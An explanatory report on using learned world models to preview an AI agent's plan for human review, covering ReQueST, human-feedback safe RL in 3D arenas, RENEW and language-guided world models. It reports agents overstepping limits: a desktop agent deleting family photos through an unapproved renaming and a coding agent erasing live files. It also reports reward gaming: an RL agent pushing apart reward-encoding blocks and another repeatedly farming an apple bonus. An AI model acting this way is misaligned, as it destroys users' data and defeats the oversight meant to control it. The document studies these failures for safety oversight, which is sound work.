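# Previewing an AI agent's plan with a learned world model: human review and revision before execution

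## What a plan preview is and what a learned world model adds

A plan preview is a prediction of what an AI agent's plan would do, which a person sees before the agent carries the plan out. An agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that operates a computer or a robot instead of only producing text. The prediction comes from a world model, a learned model that predicts what situation will follow from the current one and a proposed action. The person can approve the plan, reject it or comment on it in ordinary words, and the agent can revise it before changing anything in the real environment.

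*Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that enters an environment it has no experience of, works out a solution inside its world model, and presents the imagined course of events to a human supervisor for review. The study used game manuals in place of the supervisor's comments, so no real reviewer took part. Most commercial agents offer a more limited form of review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual operations as they come up.

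### The terms, with a shared folder as the example

Suppose an office manager tells an agent to clear out a shared folder because the drive is nearly full. The *state* is everything about the folder that affects what happens next, including which files exist, what they contain, which entries are links to files stored elsewhere, and which programs read them. An *action* is one operation, such as deleting a file. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a trained network, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The *plan* is the sequence of actions the agent proposes. Here, it proposes to delete every file whose name ends in .tmp, delete an old testing folder called mirror_old, and move the 2023 reports to an archive drive.

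A policy runs from states to actions. A world model runs from a state and an action to the next state:

ŝₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The hat marks a prediction. The model takes the current folder and the first deletion and returns a predicted folder. It then takes that predicted folder and the second deletion and returns another. The resulting sequence of states is a *rollout*, and the number of steps it covers is its *horizon*, three in this case. From the second step on, the model works from its own output, so an early mistake affects every later prediction. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), lists this compounding of errors among the field's persistent problems.

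The horizon also limits which harms a rollout can show. If a script builds the finance report every Friday from a file in mirror_old, a three-step rollout ends before the script fails. A longer rollout would show the failure, but its predictions would be less reliable and the reviewer would have more to read. Many world models give probabilities over next states instead of a single answer, so one rollout from such a model shows only one of several possible futures.

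A world model has to respond to the actions it receives. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, excludes models that merely generate plausible images or videos of the future. A convincing picture of a tidy folder is useless to the office manager unless these three actions would produce that folder. The state of the environment can also differ from what anyone observes of it. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting a file called report.txt. The command may print nothing, but a later attempt to read the file should give an error. A simulator that predicts only the text on the screen can predict the output of the deletion correctly and then, ten steps later, print the contents of the deleted file. The paper's simulator therefore keeps an explicit record of the state between steps and treats a file absent from that record as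 unknown, not missing.

Some world models don't produce anything a person can look at. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, predicts rewards and the value of positions without reconstructing the board. Zidan and colleagues note that this was enough for superhuman play. A preview, however, needs the predicted state turned back into a file list, a web page or a video.

A shared folder usually doesn't need a learned model. An ordinary program can copy the folder, run the deletions on the copy and list what has gone, and this kind of dry run is preferable wherever it is possible. The learned model is for environments that nobody can copy. Long and colleagues point out that the code or data behind a company's internal system may be unavailable while logs of past interactions with it survive, and a model can be trained on those logs.

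In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a language model on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict what terminals, web pages, phones and other software would return after an agent's action. A second language model compared each prediction with the real output and scored it for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The larger Qwen model had the highest overall score in the June 2026 comparison, 58.71 out of 100, and scored 57.73 on terminal commands. These are rubric scores, not percentages of correct predictions. Factuality, which covers such things as file contents and the values that tools return, scored lowest of the five dimensions and probably matters most for a preview.

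### The review loop

With the terms in place, the office manager's case runs as follows.

1. The agent proposes its three-action plan.
2. The world model predicts a rollout, one state per action.
3. The interface shows the rollout to the reviewer, here the office manager: 38 gigabytes free, the 2023 reports on the archive drive, and the finance team's current spreadsheets gone, because mirror_old contained a link to them.
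4. The reviewer approves, rejects or comments. She writes: "Keep the spreadsheets."
5. The agent revises the plan so that it removes the link before it deletes the folder, and the world model predicts a new rollout for her to check.
6. She approves, and the plan runs on the real folder.

Agents can do part of this without her. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), an agent simulates its tool calls in a world model, revises the plan using the results, and then selects a final version to execute. Simulation can remove mistakes the agent is able to recognise, but it can't reveal that the spreadsheets matter to anyone if nothing in the agent's instructions or its model of the folder implies that they do.

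While the plan runs, the agent can also compare the prediction with what actually happens. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a program that does this for an agent playing puzzle games. After each move, the program checks the predicted screen against the real one and stops at the first difference. However, the agent could still bypass the program and reach the game directly. In the folder, such a check would stop the plan only after the deletion that caused the difference, and a deletion that prints nothing may cause no visible difference.

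### Steps, reasons and outcomes

An approval screen can list the agent's steps, such as "delete mirror_old". It can give the agent's reasons, such as "mirror_old is a leftover test copy that nobody has opened since March". Or it can show the predicted outcome, in which the spreadsheets are missing. In this report, a *written plan* is a list of intended steps without predicted outcomes, and a *plan preview* shows the reviewer a rollout.

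The office manager could read the steps and the reasons carefully and find nothing wrong. The folder really is a leftover test copy, and the reason given for deleting it is true, but the link isn't mentioned in either the steps or the reasons.

Something similar happened in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, which reported a developer's since-deleted Reddit post, a coding agent had instructions to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. One of its eleven jobs was to rebuild a testing folder that contained 614 Windows "junctions", entries that look like ordinary folders but point to another location, here the live files. The clean-up followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. Almost any reviewer would approve the step "rebuild the testing folder", but a list of the files it was about to delete would have been hard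 to miss.

It is less certain that a learned world model would have produced that list. The agent failed to recognise the junctions as pointers, and if the same language model had also made the prediction, it could easily have made the same error and shown no problem. The predictor's independence from the planner therefore matters more than it may seem.

### What a comment can change

Reviewers' comments differ in what they are about, and an agent that misreads this will revise the wrong thing.

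The correction "Don't delete mirror_old" concerns the actions. The agent drops or replaces a step or, if it learns from the correction, adjusts its policy to choose differently in similar states. "I'd rather keep too much than lose anything with a signature on it" concerns the goal. The agent predicted the outcome accurately, but the reviewer wants a different one, so the change belongs in the instructions or in the *reward model*, a learned model that scores outcomes as people would. "That folder isn't a copy, it links to the live spreadsheets" concerns the world model. Its prediction was wrong, though the agent may have had the right goal and chosen sensibly based on that prediction.

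Actual comments are rarely that clear. "Keep the spreadsheets" could mean that the agent should skip one deletion, that the reviewer generally prefers to keep spreadsheets, or that the agent has misunderstood what the folder contains. The agent has to work out which meaning the reviewer intended, or ask.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that one correction to a world model can affect many tasks. In their example, someone tells a household robot that the floor is slippery. If that fact enters the robot's world model, it can affect how the robot carries every object in the room. Without a world model, somebody would have to retrain each behaviour for slippery floors separately. They argue that when the environment changes, an agent with m tasks and no world model needs new data for all m policies, while an agent with a shared world model needs one set of data for the model and can then re-optimise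 the policies inside it. For the office agent, one sentence about the link would bear on clearing out, renaming, backing up and moving. A false correction would also affect all these tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested language corrections only in a small grid game.

### The argument for previews

The simplest argument for previewing a plan is that some actions can't be undone. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), an overview by groups at Shanghai AI Laboratory and two universities, lists wrongly submitting, deleting or sending information among the risks when agents learn by trial and error in real systems. In February 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, to organise his wife's desktop. By his account in The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, the agent asked permission to delete temporary Office files. After he agreed, it deleted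 a folder with 15 years of family photographs. Because the agent deleted the folder through a terminal, nothing was in the trash, and he accessed the files only through a 30-day recovery feature of Apple's cloud storage.

This case only partly supports the use of previews. Davidov wrote that the loss came from an attempt at renaming, which he had not approved. A preview of the deletion of temporary files might have been accurate and shown no harm. It would have saved the photographs only if the displayed plan had included the renaming and the world model had predicted how it would go wrong.

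A second argument is that people find it easier to judge an outcome than to predict it. He and Lim (2026), in *From Control to Foresight*, observe that a reviewer who approves single actions has to simulate the consequences herself, which is hard and often goes wrong. They imagine an agent that proposes a cheap flight with a one-hour connection. The user sees the price and approves. If she had also seen a 30% risk of delay, and a later flight without that risk for $50 more, she could have weighed the two. Wang and colleagues similarly observe that nobody can tell whether it is safe to delete all .tmp files in a project directory without knowing how the project uses them. I find the argument plausible, though He and Lim offer it as a perspective and report no experiment. An outcome is also only easier to judge if the interface picks out what matters in it, since an alphabetical list of four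 hundred deleted files may be harder to review than a three-line plan.

Previews also take time. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, recommends a visual preview and a confirmation before any irreversible or externally visible action, but warns that previewing every step may be infeasible when later actions depend on earlier results. A world model eases this problem by predicting the earlier results, but the reviewer still has to check each preview. Participants wanted the agent to search files without interrupting them but to ask for confirmation before sending an email, which suggests previewing only the actions that need it.

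### When a preview helps

A preview can also make matters worse, and a little arithmetic shows when. Take only the bad plans, those that a fully informed reviewer would reject. Let b be the share of them that reviewers catch without a preview. Let s be the share whose harm the simulator shows, d the share that reviewers catch when the harm is shown, and m the share that they catch when the preview looks fine although the plan is bad. With a preview, reviewers catch s·d of the bad plans from the first group and (1 − s)·m from the second, so the preview raises the catch rate if

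s·d + (1 − s)·m > b

Suppose that b = 0.45, d = 0.8 and m = 0.1. The values are illustrative and come from no experiment.

| Share of harms shown (s) | Shown and caught (s·d) | Not shown but caught ((1 − s)·m) | Catch rate with preview | Without preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The break-even point is s = (b − m)/(d − m) = 0.35/0.7 = 0.5. On these numbers, a simulator that shows 40% of the harms leaves the office worse off than no simulator, because reviewers check less carefully when the preview looks clean.

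Whether a preview helps therefore depends heavily on m. If reviewers stayed warier of clean previews and caught 30% of the bad plans behind them, the break-even point would fall to 0.15/0.5 = 0.3, and the simulator with s = 0.4 would now help, with a catch rate of 0.50. If a clean preview did not affect vigilance, so that m equalled b, any preview with d above b would help, however few harms it showed. The danger comes from *overreliance*, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* remarks that confidently wrong proxies for the world can be worse than none. In this formula, that happens when m is low and s is too small to make up for it.

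The value of s can differ from the simulator's average accuracy. A model that predicts 99% of file operations correctly but misses every link has an s of zero for plans in which links cause the damage. The value also depends on how the agent chooses its plans, because an agent that searches for whatever scores best inside the world model will tend to find the places where the model is wrong.

The formula leaves out good plans that reviewers wrongly reject. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of AI supervisors rather than human ones, the supervisor is warned in its instructions that letting a mistake through and interrupting an agent that was going to succeed both count against it. Suppose that 10 plans in every 100 are bad. Raising the catch rate from 0.45 to 0.59 stops 1.4 more of them. If the simulator also predicts harms that would never occur, and reviewers therefore reject a further 3% of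 the 90 good plans, the office loses 2.7 good plans. That trade is worthwhile if a bad plan would erase the finance team's spreadsheets and rejecting a good one only leaves a folder untidy for a few days. It may not be worthwhile if the agent's mistakes are easy to undo.

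## ReQueST: people judge imagined behaviour before an agent acts

The office manager judges one plan shortly before it runs. People can also judge predicted behaviour much earlier, while an agent is still learning what they want. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed a method for this called ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization") in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. In ReQueST, a program makes up trajectories the agent has never carried out, a person labels them, and the agent's reward model is trained on the labels.

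ReQueST addresses two problems in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent usually has to make a dangerous mistake many times, such as falling off a cliff, before it learns to avoid it. The reward is also hard to specify. Few people could write a formula for good driving, though most recognise bad driving at once. ReQueST relies on people only to recognise bad behaviour.

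### The method step by step

The first step is to record what happens in the environment and train a world model on the recordings. Reddy and colleagues mostly recorded random actions, which nobody judged. When the states are images, one network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the world model predicts the next list, and a decoder turns that list back into an image a person can view.

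Next, a program searches for an imagined trajectory that would be useful to ask about, and the person labels each step good, neutral or unsafe. In a driving game, reaching a new patch of road is good and leaving the road is unsafe.

The labels then train the reward model, here a group of four classifiers whose averaged output gives a probability for each label. The predicted reward of a step is

R̂ = P(good)·R_good + P(neutral)·R_neutral + P(unsafe)·R_unsafe

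In the driving game the three constants are 10, 0 and −1, so a step with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a predicted reward of 5.9. The person decides what counts as unsafe, but the designers set how much it matters by choosing the constants. Here, the reward for one new patch of road offsets the penalty for ten steps on the grass. In a navigation task with a trap, Reddy and colleagues used 1, 0 and −10.

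The cycle of searching, labelling and retraining repeats until the person is satisfied. The queries help the person decide when to stop, because they show what the reward model has learned so far. The person can stop when the behaviours with the highest and lowest predicted rewards look right, and the classifiers disagree only on cases that a person would also find hard.

Finally, the agent acts in the real environment using *model predictive control*. At each step, a planner searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total predicted reward over a fixed horizon (50 steps in the driving game). The agent takes the first action, then plans again. Nobody reviews these plans, and at this stage the person's judgement affects the agent only through the reward model.

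### Choosing what to show

A person's time is expensive, so the choice of queries matters. The program looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) measures how useful a label for τ would be, p(τ) is the likelihood of τ under the world model, and λ sets how much that likelihood counts. Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J, each of which produced a recognisable kind of clip in the driving game.

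| Query | What J measures | What the clip showed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | Total predicted reward | The car driving down the road and taking a turn |
| Lowest reward | The same total with its sign reversed | The car leaving the road as fast as it could |
| Uncertainty | Disagreement among the four classifiers | The car driving to the edge of the road and slowing down |
| Novelty | Distance from trajectories already labelled | The car standing still |

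The highest-reward query exposes the reward model's mistakes because it comes from the same kind of search that the planner uses. If the reward model wrongly gives a behaviour a high reward, the planner will steer towards it once the agent is deployed. Searching imagined behaviour can find the mistake before deployment, and the person can then label the behaviour as neutral or unsafe. In the navigation task, the starting demonstrations moved up and to the right until they reached a small goal. The reward model extrapolated that going further up and to the right was also good, so the first highest-reward queries were in the far corner of the map. After the user labelled them neutral, later queries clustered inside the goal.

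Lowest-reward queries supply examples of unsafe states, which are scarce in ordinary training data because an agent that pursues reward seldom enters them. If a clip predicted to be bad turns out to be harmless, the label corrects the prediction. When Reddy and colleagues removed each kind of query in turn, the driving agent performed worst without the lowest-reward ones. In the navigation task, only removing the uncertainty queries hurt performance. The reasoning behind highest-reward queries is sound, but these experiments don't show that they are necessary.

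The weight λ sets how realistic the queries must be. When λ is zero, the search can produce impossible trajectories. In the driving game, even high values of λ produced clips that made no visual sense, so Reddy and colleagues started each clip from a real recorded state and restricted the search to transitions the world model could produce.

The most striking safety result came from the navigation task, where the reward model classified every unsafe state correctly and the agent never entered the trap, while agents trained on labels for real behaviour failed 75% of the time. However, this task did not test a learned simulator, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the movement rule by hand and set λ to zero, so each query was in effect a point on the map. ReQueST also outperformed the alternatives in the driving game, which did use a simulator learned from images.

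In all the experiments, the "user" was a program that based its labels on the true reward. When the test situations matched the training ones in the navigation and digit-recognition tasks, ReQueST lost its advantage and did no better than labelling real behaviour, and sometimes worse. Imagined queries are useful mainly for situations the agent has not yet met.

### Apples, a cliff edge and two red blocks

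Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*. Their "real" environment was a computer game set in a 3D arena, which the agent sees in first person at 96 by 72 pixels. Two apples lie in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent eats an apple by moving close to it. An episode lasts at most 900 steps, about 15 seconds.

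In one version the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off the edge. In the other it must not touch two red blocks. The distance between the blocks encodes the reward that the environment sends to an ordinary learning agent, so an agent can get a high reward by pushing them apart, without eating anything. The blocks stand for the general danger of an agent tampering with the mechanism that trains it. Both versions come in three sizes, with the hazards closer in the smaller arenas.

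Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, producing about 15,000 recorded trajectories for the world model. Their instructions were to avoid the hazards but otherwise to wander widely and look at things from many angles, because a simulator trained only on efficient apple-eating would model the rest of the arena poorly.

Contractors gave feedback by drawing *reward sketches*. As a contractor moved the mouse along a video clip, the clip played forwards or backwards and the mouse drew a curve. The curve's height at each moment was the contractor's rating of how well the agent was doing. A height of 0 meant that no apple was in view, 2.5 that one was far away, 5 that the agent was close to one, and 10 that it was very close. The curve was supposed to drop to −10 as soon as the agent came too near the edge or a block, even if there was an apple beside it.

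Sketching took only 10 person-hours. The first eight hours covered 500 clips of random actions, and the other two covered 200 clips that the program had optimised using the first reward model, half for the highest predicted reward and half for the lowest. Each clip was 50 steps long, less than a second of play.

The planner samples 128 random action sequences and imagines each one for 100 steps. It picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first 50 actions, then plans again. A full episode takes 18 rounds of planning and 2,304 imagined rollouts, none of which a person checks. Each episode takes about 15 minutes to compute on 50 machines and produces 15 seconds of play.

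### How the agent did

In the cliff-edge arena, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard reinforcement learning agent. All the falls with ReQueST were accidents by contractors as they explored. The standard agent, which received the true reward and was free to fall, fell more than 900 times even in the best case, but it learned to eat all three apples. The ReQueST agent ate about two. An agent moving at random ate one and fell off in roughly half its episodes, so the ReQueST agent was clearly competent, though less so than the standard agent.

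With the red blocks, the standard agent learned to push them apart and barely attempted the task. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, though it touched the blocks fairly often in the small arenas, where they stood in the way of the apples. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because the ReQueST agent's rewards came from the sketches rather than the blocks, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks. That is an advantage of the method, but it doesn't show that the agent would resist tampering with a reward it did receive.

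The form of the feedback made a large difference. When Rahtz and colleagues used Reddy's three labels instead of sketches, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so people could rarely use the label for eating, whereas a sketched curve could reward the agent every time it approached an apple.

Rahtz and colleagues also checked whether the simulator needed recordings of accidents. They deleted every trajectory that contained an unsafe state, trained a new world model and collected new sketches. Contractors could still see the edge approaching and draw −10, and the agent was about as safe as before.

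This is only partly reassuring for a plan preview, because a simulator trained without any falls has no examples of what a fall looks like. The reviewer sees the agent approach the edge and has to imagine the fall herself. That works for a cliff, but Rahtz and colleagues admit that it may not work for a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where safe turns into unsafe almost instantly. Deleting the wrong file is closer to the cup case because it is just as sudden.

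In a separate test with up to 100,000 trajectories of random actions, the world model's error fell smoothly as the dataset grew. The agent's performance stopped improving after roughly 250 sketches. Human judgement was evidently not the main limit, since the recordings took 16 times as long to collect as the sketches, and even the model trained on 100,000 trajectories produced visible faults.

### Judging a blurred video

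The simulator's faults affected both the agent and the people judging its behaviour. Apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and long rollouts sometimes became a jumble of colours. If the red blocks were out of view in the first frame, the simulator generated blocks in arbitrary places. Rahtz and colleagues avoided this by always starting the agent where it could see the blocks.

Contractors still gave usable feedback on this video, which is the most relevant result for plan previews. Their sketches, drawn over imperfect predictions, were good enough to teach an agent what to approach and what to avoid in an environment the contractors were not watching.

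But the instructions also told contractors to draw 0 if a clip was too blurred to follow, the same value as for a view of a bare wall. The reward model therefore received the same signal whether a clip showed nothing relevant or the contractor couldn't tell what it showed. Mixing the two may do little harm among hundreds of training clips, but it would be a serious mistake on an approval screen, because a reviewer who can't tell what a plan will do has a good reason to stop it.

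The contractors judged samples of behaviour during training and never approved a plan that was about to run. They used curves to rate how good each moment was, without giving a reason. An instruction such as "keep the spreadsheets" can't be given as a curve and needs language feedback.

Rahtz and colleagues did consider something closer to a preview, which in principle would mean running the finished agent in the simulator to see whether it is safe before deploying it. Their simulators were evidently good enough to learn from but not to vet the agent, because they neither stayed coherent for a whole episode nor matched the "real" arena closely enough. The usual substitute, measuring the reward model's error on sketches it had not seen, was a poor guide to how the agent would behave. They instead chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the "real" arena, which they acknowledge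 nobody could do where real accidents matter.

Rollouts were more useful for explaining failures afterwards. In one case, the agent turned away from an apple in plain view. Rahtz and colleagues checked the rollouts the planner had rejected and found one that led to the apple, but the reward model had failed to respond to it. A reviewer could also check rejected rollouts before execution, though the study did not try this.

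Another failure came from a hand-written bonus. The sketches rewarded being near an apple, so an agent that followed them exactly would walk up to one and stay there. To make it eat, Rahtz and colleagues added 100 points whenever the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 (on a scale that now ran from −1 to 1) and fell to 0.1 or below within 15 steps, as it does when an apple vanishes. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away, then turned back and collected the bonus again. Better sketches could not have fixed this, because the bonus was separate from the reward model trained on them. Someone watching the selected plans might have noticed the problem quickly.

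### Human feedback on rollouts since 2025

Recent work on training inside world models often omits human review. World-VLA-Loop, described in the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), trains a robot policy in a world model that predicts both video and reward. It keeps adding the updated policy's rollouts to the world model's training data, because a fixed world model fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits. The same problem could arise when an agent revises its plan after a reviewer's comment, since the second preview may cover states that the world model predicts less accurately than those in the first.

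In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) used real people and compared their method directly with ReQueST in the driving game. ReQueST took over three minutes to find each informative 50-step clip, and its best model required about four hours of waiting. In their method, a user instead drove inside the learned simulator for ten 30-second episodes, making deliberate mistakes. With the same kind of labels, these clips led to better driving than ReQueST's, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.06). The user drives before any reward model exists, so they can't target that model's mistakes. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest adding a few rounds of optimised queries afterwards.

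The user compared pairs of 20-step clips. The screen first asked whether each clip was safe, and asked for a preference only if both were. Training gave more weight to a choice of a safe clip over an unsafe one than to a choice between two safe clips. Answering took 7.9 seconds per pair, compared with 7.1 for a plain preference, and the resulting car left the road significantly less often. It also drove more cautiously and covered less of the track than the best version without safety reasons. In a harder game, the user picked the safety reason from a short menu of grass, potholes and other cars. This is a step towards telling the agent why, but it is still far from free language.

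A second person then labelled the same 600 pairs. Where at least one clip showed something unsafe and both people answered, they disagreed in only 6 of 293 cases. But both had skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, for reasons that included hallucinated images and ambiguous driving. The high agreement therefore applies only to clips clear enough to judge. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, argues that when a system filters imagined experience before training on it, the fraction it accepts is part of the result, and the same should hold for clips that people skip. A skipped pair matters little in training, where there are plenty of others, but a reviewer with only one plan to judge can't exchange it for a clearer one.

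Wrong answers about unsafe clips did the most damage. The agent still worked when Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which the car stayed on the road, but it failed once they corrupted more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips. Surprisingly, the car still drove reasonably well when the world model was trained on 25 recorded trajectories instead of 600, although that model could barely reproduce a turn and its preview of a sharp bend would have been almost worthless.

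All these methods use the person's judgement to correct the reward model and leave the simulator as it is. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) point out in *RENEW* that this can teach the reward model to favour behaviour that exists only in the simulator. For example, a faulty simulator might let an agent pass through the wall of a maze and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. A person asked which rollout does the task better may well choose the shortcut. ReQueST's highest-reward queries are especially vulnerable to this problem because they come from a search for high predicted reward.

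RENEW therefore asks which of two rollouts is more realistic and uses the answer to correct the world model. If ℓ(σ) is the log-likelihood that the world model gives to a rollout σ, the predicted probability that a person finds σ₀ more realistic than σ₁ is

P(σ₀ ≻ σ₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ(σ₀) − ℓ(σ₁))))

Training adjusts the world model until these probabilities fit the answers, so the model learns to give realistic transitions a higher likelihood. The method asks questions where several copies of the model disagree. On 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly. This suggests that a review screen should ask separately whether the predicted outcome could happen and whether the reviewer wants it.

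RENEW has not yet been tested with human reviewers. A program that knew the true rules answered every question correctly, and each question concerned a single transition. People would make mistakes and need more time. At the 7.9 seconds per comparison that Kazantzidis and colleagues measured, 1,600 answers would take about three and a half hours. Teaching a world model its dynamics from scratch took up to a million answers, or more than 2,000 hours at that rate.

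## Language-guided world models: an agent told how its world works

RENEW corrects a simulator using people's judgments of which rollout is more realistic. Each judgment provides at most one bit of information, whereas a sentence can provide much more. For example, "The plane flying away from you has the message" describes both an object's role and its movement. A world model can use this information only if it can interpret the sentence and change its predictions to match.

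Zhang and colleagues call a model that can do this a *language-guided world model*. An ordinary world model changes only when it receives new recordings, and to make them somebody has to act in the real environment, which may be slow or dangerous. A language-guided model takes a text as an additional input:

(ŝₜ₊₁, r̂ₜ₊₁, êₜ₊₁) = f(hₜ, aₜ, ℓ)

Here hₜ is the history of the episode up to step t, aₜ is the next action and ℓ is the text. The model gives probabilities for the next state, the reward r, and a marker e that is 1 if the episode ends. If someone edits ℓ, the predictions change without retraining.

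A reviewer's comment on how the environment works can therefore go straight into ℓ. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of review as in the spirit of "guaranteed safe AI", a framework that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. Zhang's group tested a simulated version of the review in a small game.

### A courier game with a manual

The game is MESSENGER, which Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021) introduced in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A player moves around a 10-by-10 grid that also contains three objects. One object holds a message, one is the goal, and one is an enemy. The player has to fetch the message and take it to the goal without touching the enemy. Fetching the message earns 0.5 points and delivering it earns 1 more, so a perfect game scores 1.5. If the player touches the enemy, or reaches the goal without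 the message, the game ends with a penalty of 1 point.

Each object has one of twelve identities, such as a mage, a plane or a dog, and it chases the player, flees or stays still. The player can see what the objects are and how they move, but only the manual gives their roles, in one sentence per object. In one game, the approaching ferry is a "deadly adversary", the fleeing plane has the "classified report", and the motionless researcher is the goal. Hanjie and colleagues collected 5,316 such descriptions from paid online workers. The wording varies a good deal, and a plane may be called a "jet", an "airliner" or a "flying machine".

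Two games can have the same objects moving in the same ways but assign them different roles, so someone who only watches the screen can't tell which object is safe to touch. Expert human players who had the manual won 98% of games of this kind.

Zhang and colleagues turned the game into a test for world models, MESSENGER-WM. They generated about 100,000 training trajectories from 1,536 games, using five kinds of scripted player: those that tried to win, stayed alive, fetched the message, moved at random, or ran straight into the enemy. The last kind is useful for previews because its games give the simulator examples of disasters. The arena simulator of Rahtz and colleagues had no such examples after they deleted the falls.

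The test games come in three settings of rising novelty, and all their descriptions are new to the model:

- In NewCombo, three identities appear together for the first time, but each keeps the role and movement it had in training.
- In NewAttr, the three identities have appeared together before, but each has a new role, a new movement or both.
- In NewAll, the combination is new and so are the roles or movements.

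NewCombo is easy for a model that ignores the manual and relies on patterns from the training games, such as the mage never standing still. Such a model will do well until a game contains a motionless mage, which it can predict correctly only by using the manual.

### How the model reads the manual

The model represents a game as a sequence of tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. Each step has one token for the action, three for each object (its identity, row and column), one for the reward and one for whether the game has ended. The model learned to predict these tokens one after another. Since the tokens include each object's position, a program can draw the predicted game on the grid for a person to watch.

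Zhang and colleagues supply every object separately, which gives the model an important advantage: it never has to find a plane in a picture. They acknowledge that learning such a clean separation from pixels remains unsolved.

Even with this help, the model must match each sentence to the object it describes. A standard Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, lets each token draw on every word of the manual, and it often learns the wrong connections. Zhang and colleagues therefore adapted EMMA ("Entity Mapper with Multi-modal Attention"), a mechanism from Hanjie and colleagues. With EMMA, the model first finds the sentence about an object, then takes the object's movement and role from that sentence.

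Each sentence j produces two lists of numbers. The first, the key kⱼ, comes to reflect the words that name the object. The second, the value vⱼ, comes to reflect the words for its movement and role. The object itself supplies a query q, computed from its identity. In the form that Hanjie and colleagues give, the weight of sentence j for this object is

γⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√n) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√n)

where n is the length of the lists and the sum runs over all the sentences. The object then receives a weighted average of the values:

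x = Σⱼ γⱼvⱼ

The object's token at first represents only a plane. The world model adds x to it, and the token then represents a plane that flees and holds the message.

As an invented example, the plane in the game above might have scaled scores q·kⱼ/√n of 0.5 for the ferry's sentence, 4 for its own and 0 for the researcher's. The exponentials are 1.65, 54.60 and 1.00, which add up to 57.25, so the weights are 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02. Almost everything the plane receives comes from its own sentence, so the model will tend to predict that the plane moves away and that the player earns 0.5 for catching it.

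Now suppose a reviewer changes the sentence to say that the plane is the enemy. The key barely changes, because the sentence still names a plane, but the value changes. The same token now represents an enemy, so for every plan in which the player touches the plane, the model should predict a penalty and the end of the game.

The model starts with a ready-made network for encoding English. During training, it learns to match the word "jet" to the plane's symbol without being given the pairing, because correct matches make the recorded games easier to predict.

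### How often the imagined games were right

Zhang and colleagues call their model EMMA-LWM. To test it, they gave it the first state of a real game and the scripted player's actions, then ran it until it predicted an ending. They compared the predicted game with the real one. A plan preview would run the model in the same way.

The paper compares EMMA-LWM with four other models. Observational gets no text, and Standard is the ordinary Transformer. GPTHard uses a May 2023 version of ChatGPT to identify which object each sentence describes. OracleParse receives every sentence already parsed into a standard form, such as "mage fleeing goal", so its results show how well a model could do if it read the text perfectly. The table gives the results for NewAll, the hardest setting.

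| World model | Precision on non-zero rewards | Precision on endings | Error in distance from player to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 0.15 | 0.28 | 3.00 |
| GPTHard | 0.25 | 0.45 | 2.89 |
| Standard | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.68 |
| EMMA-LWM | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.29 |
| OracleParse | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Precision is the share of predicted events that were right. The text matters, since the model without it was wrong about 85% of the rewards it predicted. The ordinary Transformer achieves more than half of the improvement, and the special attention accounts for the rest. The ordinary Transformer was also unreliable, matching EMMA-LWM in some training runs and doing as badly as the model without text in others.

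An example from Zhang and colleagues shows what these errors would look like on a review screen. A whale chases the player and holds the message, while a queen stands still and is the goal. Without the manual, the model misidentified the whale as an enemy and predicted that the game would end when the player met it. A reviewer would have rejected a plan that was about to succeed. GPTHard misidentified the queen as the message and predicted that the whale would flee, while EMMA-LWM got both objects right.

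With language, the model also needed much less experience. After a single step of a game, EMMA-LWM predicted the rest better than the model without text did after seeing a third of the real game. This is the main advantage for a preview, which has to be useful before the agent has done anything.

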